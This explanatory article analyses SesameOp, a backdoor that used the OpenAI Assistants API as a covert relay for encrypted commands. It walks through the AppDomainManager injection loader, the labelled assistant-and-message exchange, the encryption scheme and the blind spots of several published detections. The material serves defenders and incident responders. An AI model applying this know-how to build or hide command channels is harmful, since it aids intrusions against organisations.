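# SesameOp: malware that used the OpenAI Assistants API as a command channel

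## What is SesameOp, and how was it found?

SesameOp is a backdoor, malware that gives an intruder continuing remote access to a computer. Microsoft's Detection and Response Team (DART), which investigates intrusions at the company's customers, found it in July 2025 on a network that intruders had been able to access for several months. Its operators communicated with it indirectly, through an account at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They left encrypted commands in the account, and the malware collected them and put its results there. No AI model took part in the exchange. Almost everything publicly known about the case comes from one analysis that Microsoft published on 3 November 2025.

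### Backdoors and their command channels

An intruder who has broken into a network usually wants to come back, and a backdoor makes that possible. To be useful, the backdoor needs a way to receive commands and send back results, which security researchers call a command and control (C2) channel. In the simplest setup, the intruder rents a server, and the malware contacts it at regular intervals to check for new commands.

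That server is also the weak point. Firewalls and web proxies record the outside addresses that an organisation's computers contact, and an address nobody has any reason to visit stands out, especially if one machine returns to it every few minutes through the night. Once analysts know the address, they can block it across the network, search old logs for other infected machines and ask the hosting company to shut the server down. The Lifeboat Foundation's news item on SesameOp, *Microsoft*, mentions that dedicated servers can alert the victim and that responders can take them down.

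An intruder can avoid much of this by using a relay, a third-party service that stores and passes on messages between the intruder and the malware. The infected computer then contacts only the relay, and if the relay belongs to a large, familiar company, its address raises no alarm by itself. Blocking the relay may also interrupt legitimate work. SesameOp reached its relay through an API, an interface that lets one program use another company's service. Using an API normally requires an API key, a secret string that identifies the account making the requests. Any program that has the key can use the account from any computer, and SesameOp carried a key in its configuration.

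Sherrod DeGrippo, the host of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, said in the episode *Open SesameOp* (2026) that such traffic looks like normal API usage to a defender. On a network where many programs already call OpenAI, one more is hard to pick out, but if no other program does, connections to OpenAI would be nearly as conspicuous as connections to an unknown server. Microsoft has not said which kind of network the victim had.

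### The Assistants API

The service that SesameOp used was the Assistants API, which OpenAI offered to developers who wanted to build an AI assistant into their own software. It managed the history of each conversation and gave the assistant tools, for instance for searching files, as OpenAI's *Assistants API (v2) FAQ* explains. Much of the convenience lay in storage. OpenAI kept the settings, conversations and files on its own servers, so a developer's program did not have to. Four kinds of record matter for SesameOp:

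- An assistant was a saved configuration. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* describes it as a persistent object that bundled a choice of model with instructions and tools. It also had a name and a free-text description. The description could hold 512 characters and the instructions 256,000, according to OpenAI's *Assistants*, the reference page for this record.
- A thread was a conversation, which OpenAI stored as a collection of messages.
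- A message was one entry in a thread. It could contain text, images or attached files, and a thread could hold up to 100,000 messages.
- A vector store was a searchable collection of files. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* defines it as a set of processed files that the file search tool can use. It too had a name.

An airline, for example, could have built a customer service assistant this way. The assistant record would have held the rules for answering passengers, and a vector store would have held the baggage and refund policies. Each passenger would have had a thread, with each question stored as a message in it.

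After creating these records, the airline's program had to start a "run" to get an answer. A run was a separate request that set a chosen assistant to work on a chosen thread. OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive* describes gathering the necessary context in the thread and then running the thread. Creating an assistant required the developer to name a model, but did not start that model.

A customer could therefore create, read and delete all four kinds of record without asking a model to generate anything. OpenAI's *Threads*, the reference page for conversations, lists the requests for creating, retrieving and deleting a message separately from those that concern runs. When a program added a message by hand, the field that would otherwise identify a run was empty. The service did not require an assistant's description to describe an assistant or a message to be a question. The service, which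 OpenAI shut down on 26 August 2026, kept uploaded data until a user deleted it and set no limit on how many assistants an organisation could create. Anyone with the key to an account could use it as a shared noticeboard, as SesameOp's operators did.

### The intrusion

Microsoft says the intruders had been on the network for several months before DART's engagement began, but it doesn't give a start date.

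DART's investigation uncovered what Microsoft calls a complex arrangement of internal web shells. A web shell is a script planted on a web server that lets an intruder run commands there, typically by sending what looks like an ordinary web request. Microsoft does not explain "internal", but it probably means that the servers were accessible only from the organisation's own network, so an outside intruder could not have reached them directly. The web shells received commands from other malicious processes, which the intruders had placed at chosen points in the network and set up to persist.

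Those processes hid inside legitimate software. The intruders had tampered with several utilities belonging to Visual Studio, Microsoft's suite of programming tools, to make them load malicious libraries (files of code that other programs can use). This technique is called .NET AppDomainManager injection. Many Windows programs run on .NET, a Microsoft software platform, and a settings file beside such a program can make .NET load a particular library when the program starts. An intruder who controls that file can make a genuine program run hostile code, while the list of running programs shows a familiar developer's tool.

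The method hid the malware from a casual look, but DART could search for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded libraries they had no ordinary reason to load. The search turned up more files that could connect the web shells with the outside world. The team analyzed one of them and identified SesameOp. It consisted of a loader, which unpacks and starts the main malware, and the backdoor itself, in a file named OpenAIAgent.Netapi64. Despite the file's name, the backdoor contained no AI agent and used none of the API's functions for running a model.

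The intruders' system therefore had two layers. Deep in the network, web shells carried out commands that the hidden processes passed to them. At the edge, SesameOp let the intruders communicate with the network through OpenAI's servers. This account rests mostly on one cautious sentence from Microsoft, that the newly found files "could facilitate external communications with the internal web shell structure". Microsoft's detailed analysis shows SesameOp fetching a command, running it on the infected computer and returning the result, but it doesn't show SesameOp passing a command to a web shell. A command could have told the infected computer to contact one, but Microsoft publishes no example. Microsoft also doesn't describe the other files from the same hunt, and SesameOp may not have been the intruders' only connection to the outside.

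DART reported its findings to OpenAI, which disabled the account the intruders appeared to have used. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated that use together, and Microsoft published its analysis about four months after the discovery.

### Purpose, attribution and the limits of one source

Microsoft concluded from its investigation that the intruders wanted long-term access for espionage, and it says SesameOp's stealth is consistent with that aim. The conclusion is plausible, because the intruders stayed quiet for months and built a layered system for sending commands, whereas intruders who want a ransom eventually have to announce themselves. But patience and stealth alone would not prove espionage, and Microsoft does not set out whatever other evidence persuaded DART.

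Microsoft did not name the victim or its sector, explain how the intruders first got in, or say how many machines they controlled. SesameOp labelled its records with the name of the infected computer, which would let one OpenAI account serve several machines, but this does not show how many the intruders controlled. Microsoft mentions results that the malware sent out of the network but does not say what they contained, so it is unknown whether the intruders stole documents, passwords or anything else of value.

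Microsoft also did not name the intruders or link them to any group or country. Ten weeks later, on the company's podcast of 14 January 2026, the Microsoft researcher Anna Seitz discussed the case and again named nobody. She began to call it a sophisticated "campaign", a word analysts use for a series of related attacks, but corrected herself to "incident". That fits the written account, which describes one compromised environment. PromptRiskDB's *SesameOp*, an unofficial copy of the case's entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks that involve AI systems, lists the culprit as an unknown threat actor. In public reporting up to early December 2026, nobody has attributed the intrusion and no second sample of the malware has appeared.

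Many intruders use web shells and tampered .NET programs, so these techniques would be weak evidence for attributing the attack to a particular group.

Most articles about SesameOp retell Microsoft's analysis, and the podcast also comes from Microsoft, so the case is less well attested than the number of articles may suggest. OpenAI is the only other party known to have had its own evidence, because it could inspect the account. Its spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine, for *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*, that the attacker had tried to use the API as a relay and that OpenAI had found no evidence of any use of its models. This supports Microsoft's description of the command channel, but Microsoft remains the only source for the web shells, the length of the intrusion and the motive.

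SecurityWeek's *SesameOp Malware Abuses OpenAI API* describes the API as a link between the backdoor and the intruders' own command server. Microsoft describes no such server. The intruders must have used some computer to put their commands into the OpenAI account, but Microsoft's analysis does not show what it was or where it was located.

### Two errors in the press coverage

Some coverage gets the date of the intrusion wrong. ThreatCluster's *SesameOp Backdoor Exploits OpenAI API for Covert Cyber Operations*, a news aggregator's summary, says the attack began in July 2025. DART found SesameOp that month, but the intruders had already been on the network for several months, so they arrived in the first half of 2025 at the latest. The mistake probably came from looser wording, such as "a July 2025 cyberattack" in the Lifeboat Foundation's news item. That item also says SesameOp let the intruders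 manage machines for several months, which the evidence doesn't establish. Microsoft says the intruders were present for several months but doesn't say when they installed SesameOp, so they may have added it late.

A more consequential error is the idea that the malware exploited a flaw in OpenAI's service. Someone who read only the headlines could easily get this idea from TechRadar's *Microsoft warns a key OpenAI API is being exploited to launch cyberattacks* or Underhill's (2025) *Hackers Hijack OpenAI API in Stealthy New Backdoor Attack*. Neither headline mentions a security hole in OpenAI's software, and TechRadar's article denies that there was one.

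Microsoft states that the case involved no misconfiguration and no vulnerability, which usually means a fault that lets someone do what a system's makers meant to prevent. DeGrippo likewise said on the podcast that OpenAI had no vulnerability to patch. Readers can check this against OpenAI's public documentation, which describes every type of request in Microsoft's description of SesameOp, from listing assistants to deleting messages, as an ordinary function. The malware presented a working API key and made requests that the service was designed to handle. It did not break into OpenAI's systems or reach other customers' data, and nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that it tried. The intruders did break into the victim's network, by a route that Microsoft has not described.

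## How did commands and results pass through OpenAI's servers?

Microsoft's analysis describes in detail how the malware used the OpenAI account to exchange commands and results. It does not show the operators' actions, but the records the malware looked for indicate what the operators must have put in the account.

### The loader and the backdoor

SesameOp consisted of two files, a loader and a backdoor. The loader, Netapi64.dll, had nearly the same name as the genuine Windows library netapi32.dll, which may have helped it go unnoticed in a quick inspection. The backdoor file, OpenAIAgent.Netapi64, was scrambled, so Windows could not run it until the loader restored it.

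The intruders started the loader through .NET AppDomainManager injection, as they did their other hidden processes. *Hijack Execution Flow* (2024), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of intruders' techniques, explains that the AppDomainManager sets up "application domains", the separate compartments in which .NET runs a program. Developers can specify a custom manager in the program's configuration file. Here the configuration file specified the loader, Netapi64.dll, so the loader ran as part of the legitimate program.

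The technique hides malware well because the intruder does not have to alter the program's file. The file's digital signature, which Windows and security products use to check where a program came from, stays valid because it does not cover the configuration file. *Hiding in Plain Sight with App Domain Manager Injection*, an article from the security company Huntress, points out that the hostile code runs inside trusted, Microsoft-signed applications without exploiting a software flaw. A software update would therefore not have prevented the attack.

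*SesameOp malware uses OpenAI API for covert command and control* (2025), a summary by the security company Field Effect, mentions a fake Visual Studio debugger among the intruders' tools. Microsoft describes Visual Studio utilities that the intruders had compromised with malicious libraries, a technique that works with a genuine program.

The intruders had also disguised the loader's code with Eazfuscator.NET, a commercial tool that makes .NET programs hard for people to read. Once running, the loader created a marker file in a Windows temporary folder and made sure that only one copy of itself was active. It wrote any error message to another file in that folder. It then searched the folder for a file with a name ending in .Netapi64, unscrambled the file and ran it.

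The scrambling method, XOR, combines the data with a key, and repeating the operation with the same key restores the original. This can stop antivirus software from recognizing a file, but it gives little protection against an analyst who also has the loader, since the loader must be able to unscramble the file.

### One command from start to finish

Suppose SesameOp is running on a computer called FINANCE-12. The backdoor first reads its built-in configuration, which contains the API key and may include the address of a web proxy, an intermediary for outgoing traffic. If the configuration doesn't specify a proxy, the backdoor uses the computer's default one. It also converts the name FINANCE-12 to Base64, which anyone can decode. Base64 represents data with letters, digits and a few symbols.

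The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The backdoor requests the account's list of vector stores and looks for FINANCE-12 among their names. On first contact it finds no match, so it creates a vector store with the computer's name.
2. It requests a list of up to 100 assistants and reads their names, descriptions and instructions.
3. It finds an assistant whose description is the single word SLEEP. The instructions field identifies a thread and a message. The backdoor fetches that message, reads a waiting time from it and pauses for that long.
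4. On a later check, it finds an assistant with the description Payload. The instructions field again leads to a message, which this time contains an encrypted command, perhaps to list the files in a folder. The backdoor fetches the message and deletes both the message and the assistant.
5. It decrypts the command and runs it on FINANCE-12.
6. It compresses and encrypts the output, then posts it as a new message in the same thread.
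7. It creates an assistant named after the computer, with the description Result, and records in the instructions field where the new message is. The operators can now find and collect the output. Finally, the backdoor sends a request to the computer's vector store.

According to OpenAI's guide, the instructions field shapes an assistant's personality and defines its goals, but SesameOp used it to point to a message. The vector stores seem to have served as a list of infected computers. Microsoft does not describe SesameOp putting any files in them or explain the purpose of the last request to the vector store. That request may have shown the operators that the computer was still active.

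Microsoft explains that Result assistants carried the computer's encoded name, but not how the backdoor recognized commands meant for its own computer. The operators presumably named their SLEEP and Payload assistants in the same way, since the backdoor read the names. Microsoft first places the thread's identifier in the instructions field, but a late passage says it came from the description field. The late passage must be a mistake, because the description held one of the three labels.

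In Microsoft's account, the assistant supplied only a label and a location, and the command was in the message. An investigator who had saved only the list of assistants could therefore have seen that a command was waiting, but not what it was. Some summaries don't clearly distinguish the assistant from the message. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a page for users of its security software, says the commands were hidden in the metadata of AI assistants. SecurityWeek says the malware decoded and executed payloads "using the instruction value".

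### What a command could do

A decrypted command was a set of named values, arranged much like the data a browser sends when someone submits a web form. The backdoor selected one of these values by a name stored in its configuration and passed it to the engine for JScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript. The engine ran the value as a script and returned the result.

A small .NET module inside the backdoor handled this work. SesameOp stored the module compressed, unpacked it when the first command arrived and kept it for later ones. It loaded the module directly into memory, so a disk search might not have found an unpacked copy.

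SesameOp's operators could send a new script each time, so they could do whatever JScript supported and Windows allowed the host program to do. Some other backdoors have a fixed set of functions, such as "upload a file" or "take a screenshot", which an analyst can list by reading the code. With SesameOp, an analyst cannot tell from the malware alone what the intruders did. To find out, DART would have needed the commands, their results or traces they left on the computer.

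The arrangement also resembles how many web shells receive commands, as a named value in a web request. The intruders may have adapted this part from a web shell, although Microsoft doesn't suggest it.

### What the backdoor deleted

Microsoft describes SesameOp deleting only the records that delivered a command, after it fetched the message and before it started the command. Deleting them kept the backdoor from running the same command twice and removed the command from the account. Microsoft doesn't say whether the intruders intended one or both of these effects.

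| Record in the account | Who created it | Did SesameOp delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vector store with the computer's name | The backdoor | Microsoft describes no deletion |
| SLEEP assistant and its message | Presumably the operators | Microsoft describes no deletion |
| Payload assistant and its message | Presumably the operators | Yes, both |
| Result assistant and its message | The backdoor | Microsoft describes no deletion |
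| Thread | Presumably the operators | Microsoft describes no deletion |

The operators could have deleted any of the remaining records themselves, perhaps removing each result after reading it. Microsoft does not say what was left in the account when OpenAI examined it.

According to OpenAI's data policy as of November 2026, Assistants API records stayed on the company's servers for 30 days after a customer deleted them, or indefinitely if nobody deleted them. OpenAI also keeps logs for detecting abuse, normally for up to 30 days, but may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect someone from harm.

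If the same rules applied in 2025, investigators would have had roughly a month to recover a command after SesameOp fetched it. The intruders had been on the network for several months, so their early commands were probably gone from OpenAI's servers by the time DART found the malware. Results were more likely than commands to survive, provided the operators hadn't deleted them. Microsoft hasn't published any real commands or results from the intrusion, or said whether investigators recovered any.

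### How the encryption worked

A computer's connection to OpenAI is encrypted only as far as OpenAI's servers, where the company can read what its customers store. SesameOp's operators therefore also encrypted the commands and results themselves before storing them in the account.

SesameOp combined two kinds of encryption, AES and RSA. AES is symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts. It is fast on large amounts of data, but both sides need the key, and anyone who intercepts it can read everything. RSA uses a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. RSA is slow and can handle only short pieces of data, so programs commonly encrypt the content with AES and use RSA to protect the AES key.

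To send a result, SesameOp compressed the output with GZIP, then encrypted it with a 32-byte AES key it had created. It encrypted the AES key with an RSA public key stored in the malware and put the encrypted key and the encrypted output in the same message.

Commands arrived compressed and encrypted with an AES key, which was encrypted with RSA. SesameOp used its built-in RSA private key to decrypt the AES key, then decrypted and decompressed the command.

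### What an analyst could read

Microsoft doesn't say whether the private key for commands and the public key for results formed a pair, so the following is inference.

An analyst with a copy of the malware had the private key for incoming commands and could decrypt any command encrypted for that copy, if they could get the encrypted message. After SesameOp had deleted the message from the account, getting it might have required help from OpenAI or a recording of the computer's traffic whose outer layer of encryption could be removed.

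Whether the analyst could read the results depends on how the operators set up the keys. If they used two separate pairs, they could keep the private key for results to themselves. The analyst could then read the commands but not the results, because the public key in the malware could only encrypt. If the two keys formed one pair, the private key in the malware would decrypt the results as well. Two pairs seem more likely, since a single pair would have exposed the results to anyone who captured the malware, but the operators may have made a mistake.

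Even with two pairs, an analyst might have had other ways to learn what the results contained. The output was readable on the infected computer before SesameOp encrypted it, and the AES key must have been in memory at least briefly. An analyst who watched the malware run, or copied the memory at the right time, could have captured either. An analyst who had recovered a command could also have run it on a copy of the computer to see roughly what it returned. Microsoft does not say whether DART tried any of this.

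OpenAI warns in its guide that anyone with a project's API key could read and write that project's assistants, threads and messages. The key in the malware on one infected computer would therefore have given technical access to the records of every computer that used the same project, until OpenAI disabled the key. Microsoft says that DART shared its findings with OpenAI, but it doesn't say that the team used the key to access those records.

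Much of the exchange was readable without decryption. The three labels were plain words, and anyone could convert the computer names back from Base64. Microsoft mentions no decryption step for the waiting times, so those were probably readable too. OpenAI's reference page shows that each assistant carried its creation time, accurate to the second. With a full set of records, an investigator could have listed the infected computers and worked out when each one returned results. The encryption hid the intruders' commands and the results, but not the account's use as a relay.

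### Why no AI model was involved

Although SesameOp used AI terms, it never used a model to generate anything. Microsoft says the backdoor used neither OpenAI's agent software development kits (ready-made components for building AI agents) nor its features for running a model.

SesameOp must have specified a model for each assistant it created, since the API required one, but it never started a run. A run would have been of little use to the intruders because the model would have received encrypted text without the key. The operators chose the commands, and the JScript engine on the victim's computer carried them out.

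Microsoft reports that the joint review found the account had not interacted with OpenAI's models, or with its services beyond limited API calls, which agrees with what OpenAI told the press. The malware's code could not show this, because the operators might have used the same account for other purposes. Neither the code nor the review rules out that they used AI elsewhere, for instance to help write the malware, but no published evidence suggests it.

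Some malware does query models, such as the framework that *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes.

SesameOp had to be running on the victim's computer before it could contact OpenAI, so the intruders must have installed it by some other means. Infosecurity Magazine was therefore misleading when it wrote that attackers were weaponizing the API to "deploy a backdoor". The press reports cited here do not say outright that ChatGPT directed the attack, but wording like this could easily give readers that idea.

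## How did Microsoft and OpenAI respond, and how can such a channel be detected?

DART gave its findings to OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and its associated account. Microsoft says the intruders are "believed" to have used both. The two companies investigated together and found that the account had made "limited API calls", with no sign that it had used a model. Microsoft does not say when OpenAI disabled the key, how many requests the account had made or how long it had existed.

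The word "believed" is slightly surprising, because the malware contained the key and OpenAI could presumably look up its account. Microsoft may have been allowing for the possibility that the key was stolen from a customer. This is less likely because the account hadn't used any models, and a real customer normally would have. Microsoft doesn't say who opened the account.

### What disabling the key achieved

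Any copy of SesameOp that carried this key lost its command channel. The operators could no longer use the account to leave commands or collect unread results.

The malware, the web shells and the other hidden processes stayed on the infected computers until someone removed them. Disabling the key did not affect any second connection the intruders may have had to the network. They could also have opened another account, but existing copies of SesameOp would still have carried the old key.

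Account bans often don't stop an operator from returning. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published the month before Microsoft's disclosure, describes "recidivism" by a probably Russian influence operation that had returned to ChatGPT.

The account may also have held evidence about other victims, because SesameOp created a vector store named after each infected computer. A name like FINANCE-12 would not identify an organisation, but the IP addresses that sent the requests might. Microsoft doesn't say whether the review found any other victims.

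### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's only known public statement about the case is its spokesperson's comment to Infosecurity Magazine. Its later threat reports concern other matters. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) covers scams, influence operations and an attempt to gather information about people in the United States. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes an August disclosure that was also about propaganda.

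These reports mainly cover people who misuse OpenAI's models, which may be why SesameOp is missing from them. As a result, OpenAI has not published what its investigators found in the records.

### The end of the Assistants API

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, apparently not in response to SesameOp. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired services, the company notified developers of the shutdown on 26 August 2025, more than two months before Microsoft disclosed the malware.

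That notice came a month after DART found the malware, but OpenAI had already announced in March 2025 that it would move the API's features to a newer service, the Responses API, and retire the old one in 2026. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, quotes the company's original target, the first half of 2026. OpenAI shut the API down later than first planned, almost ten months after the disclosure.

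Requests to the Assistants API no longer work. In another forum thread, *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, a developer describes trying to retrieve a single assistant and then the full list. Both attempts returned error 404, meaning the server found nothing at that address. Even with a valid key, a surviving copy of SesameOp would fail in the same way because it needed the list of assistants to find its commands.

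OpenAI's current services still store some records for customers:

- Conversations have replaced threads. OpenAI's *Items*, a reference page, describes requests for creating, listing, retrieving and deleting the entries in a conversation.
- Vector stores remain, and OpenAI documents them as a separate feature.
- Prompts replaced assistants as saved configurations, but customers could create them only through OpenAI's website, according to OpenAI's migration guide. OpenAI scheduled their shutdown for 30 November 2026.

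The shutdown thus ended the version of the channel that SesameOp used. It did not end server-side storage at OpenAI.

### What each party could see

The victim and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. The victim's part was split between its network equipment and the security software on its endpoints (individual computers and servers).

| Party | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
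| The victim's network | A computer connecting to api.openai.com, with the times and amounts of data | The program responsible, the OpenAI account and the content of the requests, unless the organisation decrypted its web traffic |
| The victim's endpoints | The program that connected, the libraries it loaded and the files it created | The operators' activity in the account |
| OpenAI | The account, the key, the requests and their times, the readable labels and computer names, and the encrypted text | The decrypted commands and results, and the malware's activity on the victim's computers |

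The table shows what was technically possible. Microsoft has not said which logs the victim kept or which records OpenAI examined.

The network traffic and the requests to OpenAI could both have looked normal. There was a better clue on the infected machines, where a Visual Studio utility had loaded an unfamiliar library and was contacting OpenAI. DART found SesameOp through such libraries, and Microsoft does not mention suspicious traffic as a lead.

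### Why AI safeguards had nothing to act on

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and use filters to check what users ask and what models answer. Neither safeguard applied to SesameOp, because its operators never asked a model for anything. A filter on stored messages would have found only encrypted text.

OpenAI's investigators can usually read more of an account's messages than they could with SesameOp, which encrypted them. In one romance scam in the February 2026 report, OpenAI names the scammers' own inputs as its main source of evidence, and one user had given their occupation as "scammer". In another case, the investigators noted that a group of accounts was active mainly during business hours in mainland China and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI may have had similar timing and connection data for the SesameOp account, since encrypting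 the messages would not have hidden it.

### What a provider can do

A provider such as OpenAI can still act on an account whose messages it cannot read. At least four measures could apply to a case like SesameOp.

**Verifying accounts.** A provider can ask customers to prove their identity before they use an API. This makes a disabled account harder to replace, and the details may help investigators. It does little against a stolen key. Mascellino describes malware that can fall back on its victims' own OpenAI keys, so the requests come from a genuine customer's account. Disabling that account would stop the malware but also cut off the victim.

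One way to detect such a channel is to look for unusual use of the API. The SesameOp account created assistants but never asked one for an answer. The assistants had one-word descriptions, and their instructions fields held identifiers instead of instructions. Together, these signs would have been reasonable grounds for a closer look. None of them proves wrongdoing, because a developer might create records while testing an unfinished product, or encrypt messages to protect customers' data. OpenAI has not published how often innocent accounts look like this, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many false alarms such a check would cause.

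OpenAI's abuse-detection logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, but OpenAI's policy does not extend this to assistants, threads and vector stores, so OpenAI may keep those records even for these customers. The logs mostly help after someone has raised an alarm, and OpenAI usually keeps them for no more than 30 days, which is short compared with an intrusion that lasted for months.

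**Acting on reports from victims** is the only one of the four methods that Microsoft credits in the SesameOp case. An investigator who has the malware can include the API key in the report, so the provider can identify the account with little risk of disabling the wrong one. However, a victim has to find the malware first.

Closer inspection would reduce customers' privacy, because OpenAI would have to examine the stored data of many who have done nothing wrong, including some who keep medical or legal material there. Longer retention would increase the amount of private data that a thief could steal or a court could demand. The New York Times, for example, has demanded user data from OpenAI, which has published a response.

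Suspending accounts by mistake would also disrupt legitimate services. If OpenAI suspended the account of the airline in the earlier example, the airline's customer service assistant would stop working for every passenger. It therefore makes sense to have a person review accounts with unusual patterns, and to suspend them only on stronger evidence.

### Searching for programs that contact OpenAI

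Microsoft published a search, or "hunting query", for customers of Defender XDR, its security monitoring product. The query searches device records for connections to api.openai.com and counts them by day, computer and program. It then combines the counts into one row per program name, showing total connections, the number of days on which they occurred and the number of computers involved.

In the SesameOp case, the query should have returned a row for the Visual Studio utility that was running the malware. If only one computer was infected, the row might have shown one machine connecting on many days. An analyst could then have asked why that utility was connecting to OpenAI.

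The result is a list for a person to judge, and it has several blind spots:

- The final list gives the number of computers but not their names, so the analyst needs another search to find the machine.
- The query groups programs by file name. If forty developers had a genuine reason to use OpenAI through the same utility, the infected computer would only raise the count to forty-one.
- It covers only computers that report to Microsoft's product. If a computer reaches the internet through a proxy, the records may show the proxy's address in place of OpenAI's.

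The query is therefore most useful on a network where few programs contact OpenAI, or where the security team already knows which ones should.

One of the six detections on Splunk's SesameOp page, *Windows AI Platform DNS Query*, watches DNS queries, the lookups that computers make to find the address behind a name. The published version would have missed SesameOp. It matches a single domain name, which belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it covers only five programs, including Python and PowerShell. SesameOp contacted OpenAI from a Visual Studio utility. The detection is also off by default. An organisation could add OpenAI's domain name and more programs to it, but this would produce more false alarms.

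A rule from Elastic, another security company, comes closer. It covers api.openai.com and the addresses of several other AI services. To limit the number of alerts, it singles out programs that attackers often misuse, including certain scripting tools and programs in user or temporary folders that lack a trusted digital signature. The signature condition would not have caught the genuine Microsoft utility used in this attack, because that utility has a valid signature. The rule would have had to include the utility by name, and Microsoft has not said which one it was.

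### Searching for the tampered program

Defenders can also look for the way the malware was loaded, rather than for traffic to OpenAI. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has an alert called "Possible dotnet process AppDomainManager injection", which matches the technique that loaded SesameOp. The alert would be just as useful if the intruders had chosen a different relay, and heavy legitimate use of OpenAI would not make it harder to spot.

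Microsoft warns that unrelated threats can also trigger the alert. It doesn't say whether the alert existed during the intrusion or whether the victim used the product.

MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Hijack Execution Flow through the AppDomainManager on Windows* (2025) describes more general signs that defenders can look for, including changed configuration files, altered Windows settings that point .NET to a hostile library, and trusted programs that load unusual code. Several of these together are stronger evidence than one alone, because developers also change configuration files for legitimate reasons.

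Splunk's *Windows Potential AppDomainManager Hijack Artifacts Creation* describes a search for a process that creates a program, a matching configuration file and a library in certain folders. These include temporary folders, the Windows fonts folder and the recycle bin, where ordinary software rarely belongs.

This search might have caught SesameOp, depending on how the intruders installed it. If they copied a Visual Studio utility, a configuration file and a library into one of the listed folders, the search could have found all three. If they added the configuration file and library to a utility already installed elsewhere, it would have found nothing. Microsoft says the configuration file accompanied the utility but doesn't say where the two were.

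This detection is also off by default, and Splunk expects some false positives. It advises analysts to check that the program still has its original file name and to read the configuration file to see which libraries it should load.

The other four detections on Splunk's list cover files and processes in temporary or suspicious locations. They partly fit SesameOp because the loader used a Windows temporary folder. However, the scrambled backdoor had the unusual file extension .Netapi64, so a search limited to common program and script files could have missed it. The Visual Studio utility may also have been running from a normal folder.

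Defenders can search for the file names that Microsoft published, including those of the loader, its marker file and its error log. A match would be strong evidence of this malware, but the intruders could evade the search by renaming the files. Microsoft's antivirus product now also detects SesameOp, which mainly helps against copies that resemble the one DART analyzed.

### Restricting access to AI services

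An organization can also decide in advance which computers may contact AI services. Microsoft recommends setting firewalls and proxies to limit unauthorized access to services, though it doesn't single out AI. If the infected computer had no business need to contact OpenAI, blocking that access would have cut the channel even if nobody had recognized the malware. Investigators could have used a log of blocked attempts to identify which computer to examine.

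This kind of rule suits servers, which usually perform a narrow, predictable set of tasks. It is harder to apply to developers' workstations, where Visual Studio is normal and people may need AI services every day. Allowing only approved programs would not fully solve the problem, because SesameOp ran inside a legitimate one.

An organisation that decrypts its web traffic at a proxy could go further and allow only requests that use its own API keys. This would have stopped SesameOp if, as seems likely, the malware's key did not belong to the victim, but it would not stop malware that uses the victim's keys. The proxy could also expose what employees write to AI services, and it would be an attractive target for attackers.

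Decrypted traffic can also reveal programs that still request a list of assistants from OpenAI. Genuine software has had no reason to do this since August 2026, so such a program is either out of date or worth investigating.

Much of Microsoft's remaining guidance is general advice for Windows networks. It recommends protecting Defender against tampering, letting it block threats automatically, and reviewing firewall and web server logs, which might have exposed the web shells. Its advice about connections through non-standard ports would probably not have helped against SesameOp, because the malware's requests to OpenAI were ordinary encrypted web traffic.

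## Was the method new, and what has followed it?

Microsoft calls SesameOp's use of the Assistants API "novel", which fairly describes the intruders' choice of service. But the method, leaving commands for malware in an account at a company the victim trusts, was already well established.

### Earlier relays through trusted services

*AI in the Middle* (2026), a study by the security company Check Point's research team, lists Gmail, Dropbox and Notion among the services that attackers have used for C2. For each of the three, a company has described malware it discovered that used the service this way.

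The security company ESET analysed a backdoor that collected commands from attachments in a Gmail inbox in *From Agent.BTZ to ComRAT v4* (2020), and attributed it to Turla, a long-running espionage group. Later that year, ESET's *Turla Crutch* described another of the group's backdoors. Early versions of Crutch contained the details of a Dropbox account, fetched commands from it through Dropbox's official API and uploaded the results there. *BlueBravo Uses Ambassador Lure to Deploy GraphicalNeutrino Malware* (2023), from the cyber threat intelligence company Recorded Future, described malware that used Notion, an online service for notes and databases.

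Crutch closely resembles SesameOp. Each carried credentials for an account at a well-known company and made ordinary requests to that company's API, though Crutch used files and SesameOp used assistants and messages.

Check Point Research points out that these channels share a weakness, since the provider can block the account or revoke the key. OpenAI cut off SesameOp this way.

The idea of using a chatbot as the go-between had also been published two years before DART found SesameOp. *RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023) describes a working demonstration with ChatGPT. A program on a test victim's computer asked ChatGPT to look up a web page that the researchers controlled. ChatGPT fetched the page through a web-browsing plugin and passed on its contents, including a command. The program sent results back the same way, as part of the web address in a later request, so the victim's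 computer never contacted the researchers' server directly.

The demonstration worked, but not reliably. ChatGPT had to write some of the program's code, and it sometimes left out functions the program needed. Plugins disappeared or stopped connecting during the project. The website often required proof that the user was human. ChatGPT limited the number of messages, and every check for a new command used one. The program used six messages before it received its first command.

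SesameOp avoided most of these problems by not using the model. Stored messages come back unchanged, and SesameOp needed no web server behind the relay because OpenAI stored the commands. Microsoft's analysis contains no evidence that the intruders knew of RatGPT.

Shortly before Microsoft disclosed SesameOp, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) cited the method in *Living Off the LLM* as a way to hide command-and-control traffic within seemingly legitimate API calls.

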